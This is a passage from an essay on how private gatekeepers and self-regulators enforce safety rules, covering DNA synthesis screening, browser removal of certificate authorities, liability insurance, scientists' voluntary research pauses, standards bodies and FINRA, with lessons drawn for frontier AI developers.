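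The American government has taken over much of the buyers' role. Its first guidance, in 2010, was voluntary, but in 2024 it told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. A stricter policy replaced that one on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal money for the life sciences must use certified suppliers, and NIST, the government's standards institute, will verify the screening tools and test the suppliers. A buyer that breaks the rule can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. These details come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which expects the policy to be in full force in October 2027 (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

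By one estimate, federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, far above the 20% or 28% in the earlier example. Most suppliers therefore have a strong reason to get certified. However, the policy does not cover private buyers, so suppliers that serve only them have little reason to bear the cost. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says nothing requires a supplier with both kinds of customer to screen its private orders.

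Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026. In June, a group of life scientists and AI developers called for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. No country had made screening compulsory when *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* went to press in 2026. Britain has only voluntary guidance, the European Union and New Zealand were considering compulsory rules, and California's governor vetoed a state bill, partly over its cost.

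American rules could still have effects abroad, because the United States accounts for about 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic nucleic acids, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Foreign companies would have to screen orders only if they wanted to sell to American customers.

### Browser makers and web certificates

The clearest examples of private bodies forcing a firm out of a line of business come from the web. A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which authorities their software will trust. If Chrome, which has roughly two-thirds of the browser market, stops trusting an authority, Chrome users see a full-page warning when they visit the sites of that authority's customers. Those customers then have to buy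 their certificates elsewhere.

Certificate authorities and browser makers write the common rules together. Each authority pays outside auditors to check it every year. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that do not appear in public logs, which anyone can check for mistakes. In the repeated game, these logs raise p, the chance that others discover a breach.

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits. In the summer of 2011 a hacker broke in and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one to impersonate Google and spy on the email of people in Iran, where about 300,000 users were exposed. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. At the end of August an Iranian user reported a warning in Chrome, and within days the main browser makers had stopped trusting the company. It was bankrupt by 20 September. The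 browser makers' decision also inconvenienced the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates on its own sites and asked Microsoft to delay the change in the Netherlands.

Symantec was much harder to remove. Google said that Symantec's authorities had issued more than 30% of the certificates in use in 2015. That year the company admitted issuing test certificates for Google's sites without permission, and it received a warning. In January 2017 a researcher searching the public logs found more improper certificates, and in March Google proposed that Chrome gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec called the claims exaggerated. Later that year it sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. Chrome stopped accepting the last of the old certificates in October 2018. The removal took 19 months from Google's proposal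 because a sudden ban would have broken a large part of the web.

Entrust, a certificate authority, lost the trust of browser makers even though its failures had led to no known attack. It had issued thousands of certificates with technical errors and then failed to cancel them within the few days that the rules allow, saying that its customers needed longer. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from that autumn, citing years of broken promises to improve, and Mozilla followed. Certificates that Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired, so its customers had time to switch to another authority. In early 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another certificate authority.

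Several things make this penalty unusually strong. Browser makers do not depend on fees from certificate authorities, and users blame the browser if a false certificate exposes them to theft. Breaches leave public evidence. Website owners can buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere or get one free, so a browser maker can remove an authority without depriving anyone of the service for long, whereas a reactor or a frontier AI model is much harder to replace.

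The system also gives a few companies a great deal of power. A certificate authority has no independent tribunal to appeal to, and Google issues certificates itself, so it sometimes judges competitors. A 2024 European law requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from government-approved authorities, with only limited exceptions for security. Supporters see this as a check on American companies, while many security researchers fear it will protect authorities that browser makers would otherwise remove.

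### When insurance lowers risk

Insurers are the gatekeepers most often proposed for AI. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the general case that private insurers are sometimes better than government at collecting the information that safety rules require. But insurance can create moral hazard, making people less careful because somebody else will pay for the damage.

The company in the earlier example is worth 500 and could do 5,000 of damage to other people. We assume that the chance of such an accident is 1% a year, that a precaution costing 10 would halve it, and that an insurer charges exactly the loss it expects to pay.

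| | Yearly cost of the risk to the company | After the precaution | Saving | Does it pay 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | No |
| Full insurance, insurer checks | 50 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Full insurance, insurer cannot tell | 50 | 50 | 0 | No |

Without insurance, the company ignores any damage beyond its own worth. Full insurance makes it pay for all the expected damage, but only if the insurer can see whether it took the precaution. The company would never buy full insurance voluntarily, because the insurance costs 50 and going uninsured costs it 5.

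Trout makes a more general version of this argument. He thinks insurance can help most where companies are otherwise unlikely to take enough care, for instance because they could not pay for the damage, are racing for market share or have overconfident founders. He expects the largest gains in preventing catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, since insurance adds less where customers can punish a faulty product by buying something else.

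To achieve those gains, an insurer can inspect its clients, charge careless ones more, make clients bear part of each loss or refuse to cover them. It can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. For frontier AI, Trout proposes a law requiring a few major developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from one specialised mutual that they own together. He thinks such a mutual is unlikely to form without a law. Developers could not satisfy the law with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because the risk would stay with that company.

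Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though other organisations funded the research. His proposal resembles arrangements in the nuclear industry, where NEIL gives the operators' institute much of its power. American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of harm to the public. After a serious accident at any plant, each owner may have to pay around $160 million for each of its reactors.

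The best-known sceptics are the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard, but consider it misleading to suggest that insurance often replaces safety regulation or adds much to it. Their doubts are reasonable, because an insurer can profit from a dangerous client if the premium is high enough, and it may not want to pay for safety research that its competitors can use. Trout himself acknowledges cases in which insurers charged too little in order to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

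A single mutual would solve part of this problem by removing the competition between insurers, but it still would not know which precautions work. Merrill could test a lamp until it caught fire, and fire insurers had thousands of claims to learn from, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Companies racing one another would also govern the mutual, and its largest member might be the one it most needed to refuse to insure.

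### What AI developers can buy

The cover on sale is far from what Trout proposes. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money for claims and creating a captive insurer. An Aon executive said the insurance industry lacked the capacity to cover companies that build models.

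General policies have become less useful to developers. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI harms from ordinary business liability cover. Several large insurers had already asked regulators to let them write their own exclusions. Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks anyway.

Businesses that use AI or sell products built on it have more choice of insurance. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, arranges cover at Lloyd's of London for losses when a system works badly. Trout's employer tests AI agents against its own standard before insuring them, much as UL tested lamps. These insurers could put indirect pressure on a developer by charging more to cover products built on its model.

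Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, about 3,000 times even the higher figure for its insurance cover. An insurer with so little at stake has no reason to spend heavily on inspecting OpenAI, and OpenAI could easily do without the cover.

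## Scientists who agree to hold back

Researchers have held back dangerous work several times since 1939, sometimes while their government took no interest. An insurer or a browser maker enforces a rule by withholding something a firm needs, but a scientist who asks colleagues to delay a paper or postpone an experiment usually has no staff, no inspectors and nothing to withhold.

### Szilard and the uranium papers

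The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Two years later he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that British colleagues found secrecy alien to science and thought his physics unworkable, which it then was. Some suspected that he wanted money, because he had patented his ideas.

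News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

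In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about his uranium work but didn't mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French group published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

Just after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi again, and this time he agreed to go along with the majority. He asked the *Physical Review* to delay Columbia's papers, which estimated how many neutrons each atom released. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would postpone printing them. Manuscripts would circulate only among cooperating laboratories in four countries.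 Leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away and expected any secret to reach Germany. His group also feared that others would publish first, which could cost it the money to develop nuclear power. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already made the same discovery.

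An example shows why these doubts mattered. Suppose that publishing at once is worth 6 to a laboratory. Holding back is worth 10 if every other laboratory does the same, and nothing if any of them publishes. The laboratory should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all the others will. If each rival is 90% likely to keep its word, the laboratory should hold back when it has one rival but not when it has five, because the chance that all five will hold back is only 59%. The French believed that physicists everywhere were working on the problem, though only Columbia was doing a similar experiment.

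Weisskopf's plan to register discoveries was meant to help with this. If a dated manuscript preserves credit worth 3 even when somebody else publishes, the laboratory needs only a 43% chance that the others will all hold back to make holding back worthwhile, so it could still do so with eight such rivals.

After the refusal, the Columbia scientists also published, ending a delay of about three weeks. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per atom, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

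### The second attempt

When war began in September, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most American physicists continued. A US government committee on uranium let the scientists decide whether to publish. Szilard withheld a paper of his own and suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would be giving up publications they needed for their careers.

In spring 1940 Szilard asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but Columbia's senior physicist, George Pegram, asked him to comply. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner, at Princeton, to delay a paper that described what turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium. In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published the first step of that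 route, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

By then Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had a way to stop such papers. He persuaded the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on publications, and wrote to journal editors asking them to send the committee any paper on fission. The committee released harmless papers and circulated the others among a few researchers, with a promise to publish them later under their original dates. Within weeks it controlled what American journals printed on fission, about 18 months before the United States entered the war.

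Maurer thinks the embargo largely explains why Germany never built a working reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Fermi's figure might have corrected them. But Germany also gave its nuclear project far less money and labour than the United States did, so it might have failed anyway. The embargo also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing work on fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

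### Pugwash

After the war, scientists could no longer keep nuclear weapons secret, so some who feared the weapons tried to influence the governments that owned them. The Pugwash conferences began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Sundaram (2023) notes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that although both men favoured world government, Pugwash was decentralised. National groups hosted the meetings and raised money in their own ways.

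Participants came as individuals, which let Americans and Soviets discuss ideas their governments had not endorsed. In 1962, for example, some of them proposed sealed automatic instruments to detect underground nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea, but the two governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections should supplement the instruments. Their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

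Pugwash never asked its participants to stop any research, and it had no way to check whether they did. It shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, but its influence is hard to measure because diplomats were hearing similar advice from other sources, and Soviet scientists could attend only with their government's permission.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result in bacteria. Some worried about accidentally creating a bacterium that could spread cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg, of Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until an international meeting could discuss them. Nobody had been harmed, and Berg and his colleagues admitted that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile research.

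As far as anyone knows, all laboratories complied. A scientist would have gained little by breaking the pause secretly, because the reward came from publishing, and publication would have exposed the breach.

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. At first they disagreed widely. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they might be liable for harm from a laboratory accident, and the organisers drafted a statement overnight. It sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each group to one of four levels of containment. These ranged from little more than good laboratory habits to airlocks, showers and a change of clothes. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Under the statement, scientists would put off some experiments altogether, including those with DNA from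 highly dangerous microbes.

A large majority voted for it. Loke names James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer among those who voted against. All three had signed the 1974 letter. Watson had come to think nobody could measure the danger well enough to justify rules, and wanted simply to end the pause.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines for the research it funded, so scientists who ignored them risked losing their grants. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s, as experiments went on without causing the feared harm. The dissenters were probably right that the danger was small, though they could not have shown this in 1975.

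### Who framed the risk

Critics of Asilomar mainly object that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments also decided which dangers to consider. Sundaram quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who said they defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". They left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The meeting included a few lawyers but only one bioethicist, and the journalists who attended could not report on it until it was over. Maurer adds that reporters would have accused the trucking industry of regulatory capture if it had written its own regulations this way.

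Berg and other organisers later defended the narrow agenda. They argued that laboratory safety was urgent, and that they could not have settled it in three days if they had also debated the future of human genetics. They took the risk seriously enough to delay their own work, and their rules shaped regulation in many countries.

That is a good reason for leaving some questions until later, but a weaker one for leaving out the public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to study them. The panel, which had no molecular biologists, recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra precautions, and the council agreed early in 1977. Ordinary people could evidently judge the question without stopping the science. Leaving out weapons was also a serious gap, because the Soviet Union was secretly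 starting to use genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme at about that time.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might not stop it, because they recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

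In *Opening remarks* to a workshop, Smith (2025) traced warnings about mirror life back to a 1992 letter in *Science*. Scientists did little about the warnings for three decades, and some groups began early work towards a mirror cell. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had wanted to build one, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Although most of them had been sceptical at first, they concluded that mirror bacteria might spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

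They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on smaller mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They were therefore asking most researchers in the field to give up very little.

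Kate Adamala, the first-named author, had worked on mirror cells herself. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she writes that her team had no expertise in ecology or medicine and no procedure that would have alerted it to the danger. She heard the concerns early only because she also happened to work on biosafety.

This effort has more organisation behind it than the earlier ones. A non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, convenes meetings and asked the National Academies to hold a workshop, which took place in September 2025. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, scientists at a 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar urged against creating mirror life, and a UNESCO committee recommended a moratorium.

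Scientists still disagree, mostly about where to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also bring a mirror cell closer. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists consider building one a red line. Others would allow it as long as nobody puts the ribosome into a cell.

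A few scientists doubt the danger itself. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. Antibiotics might help hospital patients, but nobody could treat whole forests and crops with them.

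In July 2026 the U.S. government added a financial penalty to the pause. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers who unexpectedly find themselves doing prohibited work must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they don't, they can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must also report prohibited work they fund from other sources. The ban does not cover laboratories with no federal funding, and the policy states that stopping all such work would require new legislation.

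By late 2026 nobody was known to be trying to build a mirror organism. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to build one in 10 to 30 years. Scientists have therefore held back from something they could not yet do. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expect that some scientists may still try, because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk. They recommend that the United States work with China in particular, since an agreement among allies alone could start the competition it was meant to prevent.

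### Journals, funders and small fields

| | Who could break the agreement | How long it was only voluntary | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Any laboratory that could count the neutrons | About three weeks | Open publication |
| Fission, 1940 | American physicists and journals | About 18 months | Wartime secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Any laboratory with the right enzymes | Almost two years | NIH funding conditions |
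| Mirror life, 2024 | Well-funded groups in any country | About 19 months in the US | A ban on US federal funding |

Both cases show Loke's general factors, such as a small field and eminent supporters. Szilard could reach most of the important physicists through friends, but he needed Pegram's authority to restrain Fermi, and Breit's seat at the National Academy to restrain everyone else. Berg had the standing to ask colleagues to stop, and was giving up experiments himself.

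Journals made the 1940 agreement enforceable, because nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. Maurer adds that editors stood partly outside the community, so they could refuse a paper even when some physicists objected. Editors would have less power today, when a scientist can post a paper online without their approval.

In 2011, two groups found ways to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out details, but withdrew its objection to full publication after the groups revised their papers. The journals published both papers in 2012. Meanwhile, flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this as a 60-day moratorium, but it lasted about a year. Federal policies on risky virus research followed.

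A funder can act earlier than a journal, before anyone does the experiment. In 1981 NIH took grants away from Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. But a funder has little influence over a scientist who can find money elsewhere.

### When the researchers work for rivals

Biologists soon encountered commercial competition too. In early 1977 a laboratory in San Francisco was racing others to copy the gene for insulin, a valuable drug, and used a gene carrier that NIH had not yet certified. It destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, although many chose to follow them. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Loke quotes, later wrote that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would be much harder to reach because the field had grown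 and commercial pressure had increased.

A company can also profit from a breach without publishing anything, by using a forbidden method to build a better product. Journals then have nothing to refuse, and rivals may not notice. The company's researchers may want to stop, but confidentiality agreements can keep them from telling outsiders what it is doing. An agreement among competitors to delay a product may break competition law, which does not apply in the same way to a scientist delaying a paper.

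Companies also face different rewards. In the earlier example, a laboratory that trusted the others did best by holding back. But if a company can earn 15 by launching while its rivals wait, and only 10 if they all wait, it will launch even when it is certain that they will keep their word. A dated manuscript would not change this, because it can preserve a scientist's credit for a discovery but not a company's market share.

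Mirror life has mostly avoided this problem so far. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) notes that mirror bacteria seem to have few benefits, unlike nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. Companies can sell drugs made of mirror molecules without building a mirror cell, whereas frontier AI developers would have to hold back the product they sell.

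Companies could still have a reason to wait if each could quickly detect a rival's breach and resume work. A company that broke the agreement would then gain only a short lead, worth perhaps 7 instead of 15, and waiting would again be worth more. Detecting breaches quickly requires inspectors or another reliable way to see what rivals are doing, which the scientists of 1974 managed without.

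## Standards bodies and supervised self-regulators compared

An agreement among rival companies needs precise requirements and someone who can punish violations. Standards bodies write requirements that rivals can accept, but normally leave enforcement to others. A supervised self-regulator can also punish its members, because a government agency oversees and backs its decisions.

### From boiler explosions to a boiler code

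On 20 March 1905, a steam boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, which insured and inspected boilers, found no sign of carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover". In boilers of that period, cracks could form out of sight where riveted plates overlapped. A rule about how to join the plates could prevent such cracks, which better inspection might not have found.

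Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, after the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) helped overcome manufacturers' objections to "needless government interference", according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). As ASME's *Engineering History* recounts, a state board of five men published detailed rules the next year. Other states began to follow, and manufacturers faced the prospect of building to different rules in each one.

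In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company, proposed a single code. John Stevens, a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee, and ASME says that manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies all took part. The committee published its first code in 1915 as a single 114-page book.

ASME's boiler code bound nobody until legislators adopted it. 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had done so by 1982. A manufacturer now needs ASME's authorisation to put the ASME stamp on a boiler, and an independent inspector, who often works for an insurance company, checks the boiler during construction. Public officials also inspect boilers, but insurers do much of the inspecting.

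Boiler explosions became much rarer over the twentieth century even though steam pressures rose. The ASME boiler code probably helped, but so did better steel, welding and inspection, and their effects are hard to separate. Unlike Responsible Care, which bound only its members, the code applied to careless manufacturers outside ASME once a state adopted it.

### The Internet Engineering Task Force

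The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical rules that let computers exchange data. It has no formal members, so anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue about a draft. It also has no reliable way to decide who could vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how its groups decide without voting.

When a group has to choose between two data formats, Resnick recommends that the chair ask whether anyone cannot live with format A, and why. If the chair instead asks whether everyone is happy with A, some people will object, and the same will happen with format B. Under Resnick's approach, an engineer who merely prefers B can give way, while one who has found a technical flaw in A has to explain it. The group must then fix the flaw or give a good reason for accepting it. Once the chair judges that it has, he or she can declare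 "rough consensus" even if the objector is still unhappy, though the objector can appeal.

At meetings, a chair sometimes asks people to hum for or against a proposal, to gauge opinion without a count. Resnick argues that five objectors might prevent rough consensus even when 100 people are in favour, if the five have found a flaw that nobody has answered. A proposal with only five supporters might still have rough consensus if its 100 opponents are repeating an objection that the group has already dealt with. A company therefore gains little by sending many employees, whereas at AFRINIC anyone who gathered enough votes could hope to control the board.

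The weakness is that much depends on the chair's judgement. Resnick complained that many decisions had become hard to tell apart from votes. *Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, July 2026), a draft without official standing, proposes clearer rules. A chair would have to establish that a decision is within the group's authority and has substantial support, and that the group has handled any objections. The chair would also record why an objection failed.

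Nottingham and Resnick write that the IETF's process is not representative, and that the IETF draws its legitimacy from its expertise and the success of its standards. Those seem a reasonable basis for choosing a data format, but they are a weaker one for deciding how much risk the public should bear, since engineers have no special claim to settle that question.

The IETF can also manage without penalties because a device that ignores a common protocol usually cannot communicate with other devices. Maurer describes how customers in such markets rush to whichever standard they expect to win, so firms backing other standards must conform or go out of business. Safety standards rarely have this advantage, because a badly made boiler still produces steam and its low price may appeal to buyers.

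### National delegations at ISO

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member body per country, such as the British Standards Institution, and each body has one vote. Companies, officials and other experts take part through these national bodies.

A new standard starts with a proposal, which needs the support of two-thirds of the voting countries on the relevant committee and a promise from several of them to supply experts. The experts write a draft, the committee revises it, and all the national bodies then vote on it. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years.

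Microsoft's proposed standard for office documents shows how the two tests work. In September 2007, only 53% of the participating countries that voted were in favour, and 26% of all votes were against, so the draft failed both tests. After revisions, it passed in 2008 with 75% in favour and 14% against. Sweden's national body had to annul its 2007 vote because one participant had voted more than once. Many of Microsoft's business partners had joined the Swedish committee just before the meeting. Because countries vote as national delegations, a company can't outvote them by sending more people to ISO, but it can still try to win over the committees that decide how each country votes.

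Other standards bodies set even higher thresholds. Maurer reports that the main American body for testing materials required 90 percent of the votes at its upper levels, so 11 opponents out of 100 could block a standard. He also quotes a scholar who compared such procedures to Amish "hex signs", because standards bodies adopted them without explaining how they were supposed to make decisions fairer.

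### What a standard can and cannot do

A good standard lets people who do not trust one another use the same definition. A buyer can put the standard in a contract, an insurer can ask for it and a legislature can turn it into law, as the states did with the boiler code. By the late 1980s the United States had an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 private standards, and about 100,000 people worked on them.

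But standards bodies take time to reach agreement. The boiler committee needed four years, during which boilers changed little. A standard for a technology that changes every few months could be out of date before the final vote. Standards are also easier to write when engineers already know what makes a product safe, because a procedure for reaching agreement doesn't produce that knowledge.

Standards bodies mostly do not inspect anyone either. ISO publishes ISO 14001, the model for Responsible Care's certification, but separate certifiers decide which companies meet the standard. Many standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, so people sometimes have to pay for a convenient copy of rules that the law requires them to follow. The IETF publishes its standards for free.

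### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American stockbrokers, checks whether they follow them and punishes those who don't. It is a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), began in 1939 under a law that let brokers regulate themselves with federal oversight.

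A firm that sells securities to the American public normally has to register with the SEC and join FINRA, which has about 3,200 member firms. Expulsion effectively bars a firm from the country's securities markets, as the law firm Venable explains in *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). A broker cannot escape FINRA's rules without giving up the business, whereas a chemical company can quit its trade association and keep making chemicals.

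FINRA's members pay fees that depend largely on their revenue, staff and trading. They cannot cut FINRA's funding by voting for lower fees, because its board sets the fees and files them with the SEC. Fee changes can take effect as soon as the SEC receives them, as a notice from the SEC (2026) shows. Most major rule changes need the SEC's approval first, which can take up to about eight months.

FINRA keeps the fines it collects, which might tempt it to impose too many. FINRA (2026) says it therefore accounts for them separately from its operating budget and restricts their use. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, it invested $27.7 million of this money in 2025 in better systems for examinations, investigations and discipline.

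FINRA staff examine each firm at least every four years, and riskier firms more often. If they find a serious breach, the firm can settle or defend itself before a panel. It can then appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In one case that FINRA (2025) lists, the council fined a Utah firm, Wilson-Davis, $490,000, fined one of its managers $25,000 and suspended him from supervisory work for six months. Both appealed to the SEC in August 2025.

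FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives these totals:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits, $ million | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Repayments to customers, $ million | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

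The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found that disciplinary actions fell from 552 to 431 in 2025, while fines rose from $59 million to $75 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). A single $26 million fine on the broker Robinhood accounts for the rise, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. The number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10.

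Fewer cases could mean better behaviour or less enforcement, and the totals cannot show which. As with INPO, researchers also have no similar group of non-members for comparison, because almost every broker has to join. But FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so outsiders can study what happens after misconduct. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again, so customers and employers who check FINRA's records can identify riskier advisers.

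### Frauds that FINRA missed

In 2008 Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, admitted to running a fraud. His customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. FINRA and its predecessor had regularly examined his brokerage, but he ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, which FINRA said was outside its authority. A review commissioned by FINRA still found that its examiners had missed some warning signs.

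FINRA had less excuse in the case of Allen Stanford, whose firm sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates from a bank in Antigua. The same review found that at least five sources had given FINRA's predecessor credible warnings between 2003 and 2005, but the fraud continued until 2009.

The SEC also missed both frauds for years, even though an outside analyst had repeatedly sent it detailed complaints about Madoff and its own staff had suspected Stanford since 1997. As with the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse, having a public agency back up a private body did not guarantee that either would act on a warning.

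### Who controls the board

An earlier scandal explains why FINRA's board has a public majority. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, so customers paid more to trade. NASD, which owned Nasdaq, was supposed to police those dealers. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to do so properly and that the dealers had too much influence over it. NASD had to accept 14 reforms, including stronger public representation.

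The board now has ten seats for the industry, one for the chief executive and the rest for public members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Firms elect seven of the industry members, with some seats reserved for small and medium-sized firms. The board appoints the public members from a list that its nominating committee draws up.

On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it replace the public majority on its board with an industry majority of one or two members, as Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports. FINRA argues that its 2006 sale of Nasdaq removed the main conflict of interest, that professional staff and the SEC still protect its independence, and that more industry members would bring more expertise.

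The sale of Nasdaq partly addresses the concern from 1996, but brokers still benefit from lenient rules about their own conduct, whoever owns it. The proposal would also allow an industry majority on the nominating committee, so unless the appointment procedure changes, brokers could have the most influence over who represents the public. FINRA would keep a public majority on its audit committee.

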